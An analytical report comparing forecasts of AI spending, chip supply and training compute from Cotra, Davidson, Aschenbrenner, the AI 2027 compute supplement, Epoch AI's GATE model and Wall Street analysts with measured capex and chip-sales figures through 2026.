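| Yearly multiple | Expected before a wake-up | Expected after a wake-up | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 1.2 (world, graphics chips) | 1.25 (world, all chips) | 1.6 (four companies' capex, 2023–25) |
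| Computing power bought | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 (AI chips, since 2024) |
| Largest run's share of the world's compute | 1.7 | 2.1 to 3, up to a cap | about 1.4 |
| Spending on the largest run | 2.1 | 2.6 to 3.7, then 1.25 | 2.3 to 2.4 |

The table's "before" figures take the total growth that the *Takeoff speeds report* projects from 2022 to 2030 and spread it evenly over the eight years. The report projects that spending on the largest training run will rise 400-fold, from about $10 million for PaLM in 2022 to about $4 billion. Cotra's figure for 2030 is also $4 billion, which is her $1 billion doubled twice. World spending on graphics chips rises fivefold over the same period, so the largest run's share of that spending rises 80-fold.

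The "after" figures have a range because Davidson's numbers are inconsistent. He writes that the largest run's share of the world's compute will triple each year, a continuous rate of 110%, but his totals use 72% to 75%, only a little more than a doubling. Adding 75% for the share to 22% for world spending gives his headline rate for the largest run, 97%. Once the share reaches its cap, the rate falls to 22%. Cotra expected growth to drop to 3% at around $200 billion, whereas Davidson lets spending on the run keep doubling about every three years until it reaches about 1% of world GDP.

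Davidson based the 22% on loose analogies for how fast factories could expand. Revenue at TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, had grown at 14% to 29% a year. Munitions output had grown at 20% to 45% a year in countries fighting the Second World War, though refitting an existing factory to make shells is easier than building a chip plant. A chip plant takes two to five years to build, and if the number of plants could double in that time, it would grow at 14% to 35% a year. Davidson wrote that he would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. A rate above 40% would double production in less than 21 months, which he thought very quick for such a complicated process.

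The four companies' capex rose 2.7-fold between 2022 and 2025, from $155 billion to $416 billion. At Davidson's rate for the years after a wake-up, it would have risen 1.9-fold. Wachter and Wachter's five-company count also exceeded that, rising 2.5-fold from about $155 billion to $381 billion. All of the growth in the four companies' capex came in the last two years, at a continuous rate of about 50% a year. That is above the 40% that would have surprised Davidson, and the companies' guidance for 2026 is higher still.

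However, capex at four companies is only part of the world's spending on compute, and it can grow much faster than the total. When Davidson wrote, the market for AI chips was already growing at about 30% a year. He gave this little weight because he thought AI chips were probably taking factory space from other chips. Some of the boom surely came from the same shift. Capex also includes buildings, power equipment and higher prices, which his forecast leaves out. The capex figures are strong evidence that buyers became willing to pay much more, but weaker evidence that the world's chip factories expanded faster than he thought possible.

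Comparing only AI chips avoids some of these problems, and spending still exceeds the forecast. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the market at about $20 billion a year and cites extrapolations in which it grows 15-fold by 2030, to $300 billion. If growth were steady from 2022, sales in 2025 would be about $55 billion. The four companies spent up to $165 billion on AI computing equipment that year. Even if only half of that went on chips, they spent more than the forecast for the entire market.

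The gap is wider for computing power. Davidson's rates for spending and chip prices after a wake-up imply that the world would buy about 1.6 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Buyers of AI chips have been getting about 2.5 times as much each year since 2024, and in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that total AI compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI also found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, because it shipped about 65% more chips and they were more powerful on average. Deliveries are uneven, so one supplier's quarter is weak evidence about the market, but it does not suggest a slowdown.

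Davidson's projected cost for the largest training run, starting from PaLM's $10 million, reaches only about $95 million in 2025, well below the estimate for GPT-4.5. Most of that shortfall came from his starting point. He used the largest run that was public in July 2022, but GPT-4, which was not yet public, cost about five times as much as PaLM. A path from GPT-4's $50 million to the same $4 billion in 2030 reaches about $260 million in 2025. Growth is a better test of his forecast than level. The cost of the largest run grew 2.3-fold to 2.4-fold a year, only slightly faster than he expected before a wake-up and slower than his lowest rate for after one.

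This measure was unlikely to show a wake-up clearly, because Davidson expected the cost of the largest training run to grow fast with or without one. At the lower of his two rates, a wake-up raises growth only from 2.1-fold to 2.6-fold a year. Estimates of a run's cost are so rough that a difference of that size could go unnoticed over two years.

A wake-up should be clearer in the share of the world's compute that goes into one training run, since that share can rise without new factories. Davidson's example of a very fast takeoff is one large actor buying most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and using it to make the largest run a hundred times bigger. Nothing like that happened in 2024 or 2025. The compute in the largest run has grown about 3.6-fold a year on Epoch AI's figures, and the compute of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold, so the share rose about 1.4-fold a year, which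 is less than Davidson expected even without a wake-up. His measure also counts graphics chips for other uses, which probably grew more slowly than AI chips, so the rise may be somewhat larger by his definition.

A slow rise in the share leaves more headroom for later. Davidson put the headroom at 3 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in 2022 and expected only 1 to 2 to remain by 2030. If the share keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, about 2 to 3 OOMs will remain in 2030. In that case, a developer or government that decided late in the decade to concentrate its chips could make a bigger jump than he expected.

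### Research spending

The largest change in Davidson's model after a wake-up is in chip research, where growth rises from 4% a year to 17%. He based the 17% on research budgets that had grown under pressure. American defence research grew 15% a year between 1950 and 1962, and space research grew 36% a year between 1954 and 1966, though from a small base. Among companies with fast-growing revenue, research spending grew 17% a year at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, and 19% at Nvidia, both between 2016 and 2021.

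Even a complete wake-up in 2024 would have had little effect on chip prices by the end of 2026. In the model, each doubling of the total ever spent on chip research leads to about five doublings in operations per dollar. That total is large, so faster yearly spending changes it slowly. Davidson calculates that if annual spending growth jumped from 5% to 17%, growth in the total would take about eight years to pass 10%. He worried that the model was too slow because it didn't include a single large jump in research budgets, which real companies might make. He was also unsure that the industry could use so much extra money productively.

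Growth in software research changes much less in the model, from 20% a year to 25%, because the field was already expanding fast. Estimates based on the number of people publishing papers put annual growth between 2012 and 2020 at 20% in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Davidson thought these figures were too high and used the bottom of the range. In the model, 25% annual growth in research produces 31% annual growth in software, so algorithms would double in efficiency about every 2.2 years even after a wake-up.

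### How much of the error was about spending

By 2026, many people in the field thought Cotra's central estimate of transformative AI around 2050 was about twenty years too late. Scott Alexander examined why in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. The comparison has yearly multiples for companies' willingness to spend, the price of compute and the length of training runs, which together give the multiple for physical compute. It has a separate multiple for algorithmic progress.

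He finds that Cotra and Davidson were both close on willingness to spend and on price, but neither allowed for training runs getting longer. They assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the measured figure was about 200%, or threefold. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

These totals allow a rough split of the forecast error between algorithms and physical compute. If algorithms were to contribute 1.3-fold of the expected 3.6-fold annual growth, physical compute had to contribute about 2.8-fold. The measured figures were 3.0-fold for algorithms and 3.6-fold for physical compute, so algorithms exceeded the forecast by a factor of 2.3 each year and physical compute by a factor of 1.3. Over five years, these gaps compound to about 65-fold for algorithms and less than fourfold for physical compute. On a logarithmic scale,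 about three quarters of the error came from algorithms.

Spending errors can account for at most the remaining quarter, provided the price forecasts were about right. Astral Codex Ten counts the length of runs separately from spending, but in Cotra's framework longer runs count as spending, since renting the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much. The combined error is still only about 1.3-fold a year.

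This division makes the spending forecast look better than it was, because Cotra expected most of the fast growth to happen before 2025. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives her later rates as about 28% a year each for spending, price and algorithms. Together those make effective compute grow 2.3-fold a year and physical compute only about 1.75-fold. If physical compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year after 2025, it would outgrow her forecast by a factor of two each year, which is nearly as large as the error on algorithms. The spending forecast was good for the early 2020s, but it will look much worse if the largest runs keep growing at their recent pace.

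The review also credits both forecasters with having "more or less predicted the giant data center buildout", which is too generous because they predicted the cost of a single training run, and most of the money in the boom went elsewhere. OpenAI's compute cost about $7 billion in 2024, and the final run for GPT-4.5 took only about 6% of it. Cotra's path implied a $1 billion run in 2025 but gave no particular reason to expect $416 billion of capex.

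### Why the algorithm forecast was so low

Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less, which implies a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers improve faster when they can work directly on a well-defined test, and nobody had a transformative model to test against. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast, and that many readers would want to change her numbers.

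According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and most of the simple improvements had already been made. Improving the most capable models is hard, so there was still much to gain there. Cotra had therefore adjusted the estimate in the wrong direction.

Davidson knowingly made the same choice. Most measurements in particular fields showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he assumed 2.5 years, as Cotra had, to be conservative. Before the boom, one of his reviewers objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the advantage of better algorithms grows with the size of the run instead of multiplying compute by a fixed amount. The evidence was that the transformer's errors fell faster with added compute than those of the LSTM, the older language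 model design it replaced. If that pattern continued from runs of 10²⁴ operations to runs of 10³⁶, a fixed multiplier would understate the gain by a factor of about 150. The reviewer also suggested running Davidson's model from 2012 to see how well it predicted the following ten years.

Other critics found the same weakness in Cotra's forecast in other ways. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave algorithmic progress as a secondary example. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who had two more years of data than Cotra, correctly expected faster algorithmic progress. He also objected that she had used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. A range that included a threefold yearly gain would have given early dates a higher probability. Her model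 put less than a 10% chance on timelines as short as the 2026 median.

The error on algorithms could in principle come from underestimating spending, since companies pay for the research that produces better algorithms. In Davidson's model, research inputs must grow about 2.4-fold a year for algorithms to improve threefold a year, and he expected inputs to grow 1.28-fold a year after a wake-up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute budgets, which pay for a great deal of research, did grow three- to fourfold a year. But algorithms were already improving at close to their later pace before the boom began, so most of this error would have appeared without it. Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate from December 2022, based on historical data, that the compute needed for a fixed result was halving every nine months, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

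## Did spending match the forecasts made during the boom?

Most forecasters writing in 2024 and 2025 underestimated AI spending, even though they could already see it rising. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Romeo Dean both thought AI might do most mental work within a few years, but their forecasts for 2026 were only half and three fifths, respectively, of what the world is now on course to spend. Wall Street analysts forecast only a year or two ahead and could use the companies' own guidance, but their forecasts were too low three years running. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, was too high instead, with an ideal level of investment for 2025 more than fifty times what companies spent.

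### Aschenbrenner's path to $8 trillion a year

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. One essay, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, projects the world's total AI investment and the size of the largest training cluster, the group of linked chips on which a developer trains its biggest model. It measures clusters in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the time, that would provide the same processing power.

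| Year | World AI investment | Largest cluster | Cost of that cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 10,000 H100e | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | $150 billion | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | $500 billion | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

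Aschenbrenner projected future clusters by starting with the one that trained GPT-4 and extending the recent growth in training compute, about threefold a year. His costs are far higher than the cost of a training run because he counted the whole cluster. He argued that nobody can rent one of the largest clusters for just three months, and that a developer also needs it for experiments and failed runs. He therefore priced GPT-4's cluster at about $500 million, based on 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips at $1 an hour each for two to three years.

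He guessed that total investment would double each year, growing more slowly than the largest clusters. He based his starting point of $100–200 billion for 2024 mainly on Nvidia's data-centre sales, which he expected to reach about $25 billion a quarter, and on the rule that chips make up a little over half of a data centre's cost.

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts this year's worldwide total at about twice Aschenbrenner's figure. The bank started with the capital spending of American hyperscalers, subtracted their 2022 spending as a rough measure of non-AI spending, and added private and foreign companies. Checks against suppliers' profits and against trade and government data both gave about $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner had expected the total to pass that level in 2027.

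His projected cluster sizes are harder to check. OpenAI and xAI each had a cluster of at least 100,000 H100s by about the end of 2024, as he projected. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity across all its sites. According to Epoch AI, some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026, so a single 1 GW cluster would be about a fifth of either company's total.

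The later rows of Aschenbrenner's table look too high. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates the growth of the largest clusters to about 9 GW in 2030, compared with his 100 GW. Two assumptions explain most of the difference. He held power at about 1 kW per H100e, although chips have been getting about 26% more efficient each year, and he assumed that clusters' computing power would grow 3.2-fold a year, although that of the leading company systems had grown 2.7-fold. With the slower growth and the efficiency gain, his 100 MW cluster of 2024 would reach about 10 GW in 2030.

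Aschenbrenner also recalled that he and some colleagues used to build economic models with a hypothetical "AI wakeup", after which investment climbed until several percent of GDP went into the largest training runs. He declared that "2023 was 'AI wakeup'", citing Nvidia's data-centre sales, which had risen from an annual rate of about $14 billion to about $90 billion in a year. The four largest hyperscalers' total capex didn't rise in 2023, so the change he saw was at first a change in what companies bought. The largest training run still costs a tiny fraction of 1% of GDP, far below the several percent in his old models.

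### The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many chips that would involve and who would have them. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he built his totals up from the supply chain.

He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Better designs would multiply the stock by 1.35 a year and greater production by 1.65. To estimate production growth, he looked for the stage of manufacturing that would run short first. AI chips used only about 3% of TSMC's most advanced capacity in 2023, so he ruled out a shortage in processor manufacturing until after 2027. He instead expected the limits to be high-bandwidth memory and the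 packaging that joins it to processors. Suppliers planned to expand both about 1.6-fold a year. He thought they would beat their plans and double both each year, but he lowered his estimate to 1.65-fold because each generation is harder to make.

Dean estimated spending by multiplying the number of chips, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), by a cost per H100e and adding the cost of data centres. He expected the cost per H100e to fall from $40,000 in 2024 to $15,000 in 2027. He also expected the leading AI company, which he modelled on OpenAI, to raise its share of the world's chips from about 5% to between 15% and 20%, which would make its compute grow about 3.4-fold a year.

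| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million |
| Leading company's chips, end of 2025 | about 1.6 million H100e | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute bill, 2025 | $16 billion | about $17 billion |
| Leading company's compute bill, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion (planned) |
| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | 10 GW | "low double-digit" GW (OpenAI's own forecast) |
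| World AI data-centre spending, 2023–25 | $780 billion | about $800 billion |
| World AI data-centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | about $1 trillion |

The chip counts in the last column come from Epoch AI, and the estimates of world spending come from Goldman Sachs. The Goldman figure for 2023 to 2025 is the cumulative $1.8 trillion it expects by the end of 2026 minus the $1 trillion for 2026. Dean also gave lower figures for the leading company's bill, $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026, but they are a worse match.

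Dean's forecast for 2025 was very good, although he wrote it in April of that year, when he had already seen the companies' spending plans. His forecast for 2026 spending was much too low, and higher prices probably account for about half of the error. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold this year, as it did in the year to November, the world will add about 32 million H100e, compared with the 25 million he forecast. That would be 1.3 times as many chips for 1.7 times as much money, so spending per H100e would be about 1.3 times what he forecast. Some of the difference may be advance spending on buildings and equipment for 2027, and the rest is because chips cost more than he assumed. He had identified memory as a bottleneck but still expected the cost of computing power to keep falling quickly.

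### What GATE's planner would spend

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) estimates how much the world would invest if it knew what automation was worth and spent accordingly. The model is "endogenous" because it calculates investment itself, whereas Davidson's model takes a growth rate for investment as an input. In GATE, an imaginary planner makes every investment decision for the world economy to maximize people's consumption over time, counting later consumption for somewhat less.

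The *GATE* paper (2025) sets out the calculation in three linked parts:

1. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, and AI. The AI budget pays for chips, chip plants and data centres, and for research into better hardware and software. Together these determine the stock of effective compute.
2. The planner divides the compute between training and running AI. More training compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more running compute supplies more digital workers for the tasks it can already do.
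3. AI, people, capital and natural resources together produce the next year's output. Tasks that only people can do hold the total back, because a shortage of one kind of work makes the rest less useful. The planner then divides up the larger output, and the cycle repeats.

The planner moves money into AI until the last dollar invested is worth as much as a dollar consumed. Spending early makes automation arrive sooner. Suppose full automation would add $50 trillion a year to output, about what the world pays its workers, and would otherwise arrive in ten years. Bringing it forward by a year would add $50 trillion of output, worth about $31 trillion today at a 5% discount rate. A planner could therefore justify giving up a large part of one year's output to automate a year sooner. The planner would stop well short of $31 trillion, since losing a quarter of their consumption would hurt people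 more than the same sum would help them once they are rich.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, June 2025) reported that in the model's default run, the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Three months earlier, Epoch AI had put it at almost $20 trillion and called the result unrealistic. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will be about 0.9% of world output in 2026, after another year of the boom.

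Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap with two optional features of the model. The first assumes that companies keep only part of the benefit of their research, because competitors copy it and customers get it cheaply. That feature alone barely changed the model's investment in 2025. The second makes investors uncertain about how far automation can go. In the test, investors saw a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could eventually do everything. With both features on, investment fell to about 15% of world output, still roughly seventeen times the 2026 share. In the model, a 50% chance of full automation is valuable enough to justify enormous spending.

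GATE's default model includes adjustment costs, which make building more expensive the faster the planner tries to do it, so the $25 trillion already allows for them. These costs must be set far too low for the short run. Davidson estimated that nobody could have spent $100 billion on AI chips at ordinary prices in 2022, and GATE's planner spends 250 times as much in its first year. Chip plants and power stations take years to build, so $25 trillion of them could not have been built in 2025 at any price.

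Potlogea and Ho listed other possible reasons for the gap, including future regulation, taxes on AI profits, the cost of automating physical work, and investors' habit of assuming that the future will resemble the past. They said they could not tell which mattered most and that the model might be wrong in ways that investors can see. On balance, they took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That conclusion is weakened because the planner invests so much in expectation of very fast growth. The same default settings made the world economy grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely.

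Sceptics objected that the model leaves out the slow spread of technology through companies, the robots that physical work would need, and the market power of AI firms. Each omission makes early investment look more attractive than it is. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, an AI safety researcher, apparently Ryan Greenblatt, argued instead that the model effectively ignores AI that is faster or better than people, which could speed up research and perhaps the building of chip plants. Even the model's most aggressive preset was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely. He also pointed out that the model has no separate budget for research experiments, although he thought laboratories used more compute for those than for training or useful inference. But he thought it was better than earlier models, including Davidson's, at representing the loop in which automation earns money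 that pays for more chip plants.

GATE is more useful as an upper limit on spending than as a way to date a wake-up, because its simulated planner takes full automation into account from the first year. In the default run, the planner has perfect foresight of what AI will be able to do, and even with uncertainty switched on, it gives serious weight to full automation from the start. If investors shared the planner's expectations, they would want to spend many times more than they do now, and factory capacity would limit their spending long before their willingness to pay did. Spending in the boom is far below that level, but it would also be far below it in the early years of a wake-up.

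### Analysts have come in low three years running

According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), hyperscaler capex grew more than 50% in both 2024 and 2025. At the start of each year, the consensus (the average of Wall Street analysts' estimates) had implied growth of about 20%.

The forecasts for 2026 followed the same pattern. JPMorgan's analysts expected growth of 30%, according to Fortune (2025). Edwards (2026) reported in *The $600 billion wave of AI 'capex' growth boosting stocks* that in January 2026 Goldman Sachs forecast $539 billion, up 36% from $398 billion. Bank of America also expected 36% growth, to $641 billion on a wider definition. By October, the four largest hyperscalers had given guidance of $720–740 billion. Goldman Sachs's forecast was about a quarter below that guidance, and the companies now plan twice the growth it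 expected.

Analysts kept predicting a slowdown that did not come. In December 2025 they expected year-on-year growth to fall to 25% by the end of 2026, but in the third quarter of 2026 it was 84%. Fortune (2026) reported that the January 2026 consensus implied average spending of $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027, or $1.5 trillion in total. For the four companies alone, 2025 spending and 2026 guidance add up to about $1.15 trillion. For the January consensus to be right, they would have to halve their capex in 2027, but Amazon and Alphabet have already said theirs will rise.

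The research firm TrendForce updates its forecasts often enough to show its errors shrinking step by step. Its October report, *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), covered five American cloud companies and three Chinese ones. TrendForce has raised its growth forecast for 2026 six times since then. The trade publications Evertiq and Telecompaper reported two of the revisions, in *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) and *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

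| Forecast for 2026 | Companies | Total | Growth on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | over $520 billion | about 24% |
| November 2025 (TrendForce) | 8 | over $600 billion | 40% |
| February 2026 (TrendForce) | 8 | over $710 billion | 61% |
| May 2026 (TrendForce) | 9 | about $830 billion | 79% |
| Early August 2026 (Evertiq) | 9 | $887 billion | about 90% |
| Late August 2026 (TrendForce) | 9 | about $920 billion (from growth) | 98% |
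| October 2026 (Telecompaper) | 9 | $957 billion | 106% |

The ninth company is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Adding it raised the totals but explains little of the rise in the growth rate, which more than quadrupled in a year.

These forecasts mostly follow what the companies announce. TrendForce said it raised its forecast in May because American cloud companies had just raised their guidance. Companies rarely announce spending they have not yet approved, so forecasts based on guidance leave out later approvals. That makes the analysts' errors less surprising. Because the analysts work from the same announcements, their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

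Higher prices account for some of the forecasts' shortfall. TrendForce estimated that memory chips would take up 47% of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, because memory prices have soared since the second half of 2025. The 2027 figure is hard to believe because buildings and power equipment make up about a third of the cost of an AI data centre, which would leave almost nothing for processors. A better guide is TrendForce's statement that rising component costs made up roughly $25 billion, or about 13%, of the $190 billion that Microsoft was planning in May. If the other companies faced similar increases, guidance excluding those increases would total about $635 billion, still almost $100 billion above what Goldman Sachs expected in January.

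Longer-range forecasts may also be too low. In a forecast that seems to date from 2024, the research firm Omdia expected the AI chip market to grow from $78 billion that year to only $151 billion in 2029, according to UKTIN's *Omdia*. The four largest hyperscalers spent up to $165 billion on computing equipment in 2025, most of it probably for AI. S&P Global (2026) raised its forecast for AI infrastructure after the 2025 results beat it, and now expects revenue to grow 28% a year until 2030. Goldman Sachs's baseline has AI capex growing 16% a year, from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. The bank derived it from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's sales, so it inherits any caution in them. TrendForce now expects nine companies to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, up from its earlier forecast of about $1.3 trillion. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3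 Trillion By 2027* (2026) also expects hyperscalers to pass $1.3 trillion.

The three misses don't show that the forecasts for 2027 are also too low. They all came during one boom, so they are closer to one observation than to three, and analysts who wrongly predicted a slowdown in earlier years could still be right about 2027.

### Which reasons held up

Aschenbrenner expected companies to keep investing as long as the revenue from each tenfold increase in cluster size covered its cost. OpenAI's annual revenue rate had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. Extending that pace, he suggested that one large technology company could have $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026, though doubling every six months from $2 billion would actually take until about December 2026. He thought the largest companies would then be willing to go "all out" and invest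 hundreds of billions of dollars each.

Spending rose faster than Aschenbrenner forecast. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, and worldwide spending reached $1 trillion a year earlier than he expected. S&P Global Ratings expects the six largest hyperscalers to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, meaning their capex will exceed the cash their businesses bring in. Debt, leases and guarantees are covering more of the gap. This financing is consistent with Aschenbrenner's forecast, which allowed for investment to "outpace revenue" and included very large bond sales. But he expected spending to depend on returns that had already appeared, while the companies have borrowed against returns they expect.

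AI revenue has still grown quickly. Dean forecast that the leading company would earn $14 billion in 2025 and $45 billion in 2026. A comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the people behind *AI 2027*, says AI labs' revenue is ahead of the scenario.

Dean's own reasons have held up better. He counted factories' plans and companies' budgets, and both turned out roughly as he described until prices rose. He labelled the parts on production and distribution as mostly independent of the scenario, so their accuracy is not evidence that the rest of *AI 2027* will come true. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had been surprisingly slow, while OpenAI's compute was on schedule. In the scenario, chips and capabilities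 rise together, but in 2025 only chips kept to the predicted pace. This suggests that buyers were paying for what they thought AI would do later, although one year's grading is limited evidence.

Aschenbrenner and Goldman Sachs disagree most about future spending. Goldman projects AI investment of 1.3% of world output in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028, or about $1.5 trillion and $1.7 trillion if world output grows 5% a year in dollars. That is well above Aschenbrenner's path in 2027 but below his $2 trillion in 2028. Goldman also said the consensus forecast for 2027 is probably too low.

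## Was the boom a continuation of earlier growth?

The boom continued earlier growth in the largest training runs. Their compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2020, with no visible change of pace after ChatGPT's release. The four largest hyperscalers' capex fell below its earlier trend in 2023, had returned to that trend by 2025, and is now far above it. Sales of AI chips departed from their earlier trend in 2023, a year before total capex rose.

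### How steady growth can look like a sudden boom

One argument for continuity is that companies' AI spending grew every year in the 2010s but was too small to show in the accounts of firms that spent tens of billions of dollars on warehouses and ordinary servers. Once AI spending became large enough to move the total, outsiders who saw only the total would think a boom had begun, even if companies had not changed their plans.

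Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on ordinary equipment, growing 10% a year, and $2 billion on AI, doubling every year.

| Year | Ordinary capex, $ billions | AI capex | Total | Growth in total on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 102 | – |
| 2 | 121 | 8 | 129 | 13% |
| 4 | 146 | 32 | 178 | 20% |
| 6 | 177 | 128 | 305 | 36% |
| 8 | 214 | 512 | 726 | 61% |

The total's growth rate is the average of the two parts' growth rates, weighted by each part's share of the previous year's spending. In year 7, AI makes up 57% of the total, so the total grows by 0.57 × 100% + 0.43 × 10%, or 61%, in year 8, even though neither part's rate has changed.

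The real figures for 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern. On rough estimates, the four companies' AI spending grew 2.5-fold in 2025, from $100 billion to $250 billion, while their other capex grew 10%, from $151 billion to $166 billion. If other capex grows 10% again, the 2026 guidance of about $730 billion leaves roughly $550 billion for AI, 2.2 times the 2025 figure. Total capex growth would then rise from 66% to about 75%, even though AI spending would grow more slowly than in 2025.

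When two parts of a total each grow at a constant rate, growth in the total rises gradually, by a few points a year at first. The four companies' capex does not fit this pattern, because it did not grow in 2023 and then grew 63% in 2024.

### Capex since 2015

The infographics site Voronoi puts the four companies' capex at $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020, which is growth of 32% a year. Fitzgerald's figure for 2022 is $155 billion, which is growth of 28% a year from 2020. Growth averaged 31% a year over the seven years before ChatGPT could have affected budgets, and the table extends that rate.

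| $ billions | 31% trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 203 | 154 |
| 2024 | 265 | 251 |
| 2025 | 346 | 416 |
| 2026 | 452 | about 730 (guidance) |

Continuing the trend from seven years of cloud building would have meant spending $813 billion from 2023 to 2025, and the companies spent $821 billion. On this measure, the boom up to the end of 2025 was a pause followed by a catch-up. The guidance for 2026 is about 60% above the trend, which a catch-up can't explain.

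This comparison combines two sources, and Voronoi probably leaves out leases, since it gives $224 billion for 2024 while Fitzgerald gives $251 billion. If Voronoi's 2015 figure is too low by the same proportion, the earlier growth rate was closer to 29%, and the companies' spending over the three years was still only about 5% above the trend.

Most published growth rates for the boom cannot show whether it broke from the earlier trend. Epoch AI's figure of 72% a year comes from a curve fitted to quarterly spending from the second quarter of 2023, close to the low point, and its data go back only to the start of 2022. From 2022 to 2025, the four companies' capex grew 39% a year, not much faster than before. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that hyperscalers' quarterly capex and added capacity had both "ballooned" since ChatGPT. That is true of the dollar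 amounts, but they would also have risen sharply on the old trend.

### AI chip sales

Chip sales are a better test because they leave out warehouses and most ordinary servers. The market for AI chips was growing about 30% a year when Davidson wrote his report. Epoch AI has since estimated how many of each type of chip the main designers sold in every quarter from 2022, and multiplied the numbers by a typical price. Its estimates for Nvidia add up to sales of $2.7 billion in both the second and third quarters of 2022, $2.5 billion in the fourth, and $11.4 billion in the last quarter of 2023.

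That is a 4.6-fold rise in a year. At 30% a year it would have taken almost six years. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You calls the rise discontinuous and says sales growth then settled at about 70% a year. So sales jumped, then kept growing at more than twice the old rate. The computing power of the chips sold followed a similar path, growing roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

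Some of the jump may have been delayed demand. Sales of Nvidia's older A100 chip halved between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, just as the much faster H100 was arriving, so some buyers were probably waiting for it. But sales for all of 2023 were about three times those of 2022, and a few quarters of waiting can't explain an increase that large.

The earlier trend broke in 2023, when the four companies' total capex was flat. Buyers first moved money into AI chips, and hyperscalers raised their overall budgets a year later. The argument that the boom continued earlier growth depends on AI spending having grown at a constant rate, but its growth rate changed.

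### The compute used in training

In Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, researchers tested directly for a change in growth. They fitted four kinds of curve to models released between 2010 and May 2024:

- an exponential with one constant rate
- an exponential whose rate changes at some date
- an exponential that jumps to a new level
- a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising.

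A more complicated curve can fit the data more closely even when the added complexity reflects nothing real. The researchers therefore used a score that penalises complexity, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data. Across all notable models, compute grew 4.1-fold a year, and none of the more complicated curves beat a constant growth rate in even half of the resamples. Among models that were in the top ten by compute when they were released, a curve with a change in growth rate beat the constant rate in every resample. The change was a slowdown to 4.2-fold a year in about 2018.

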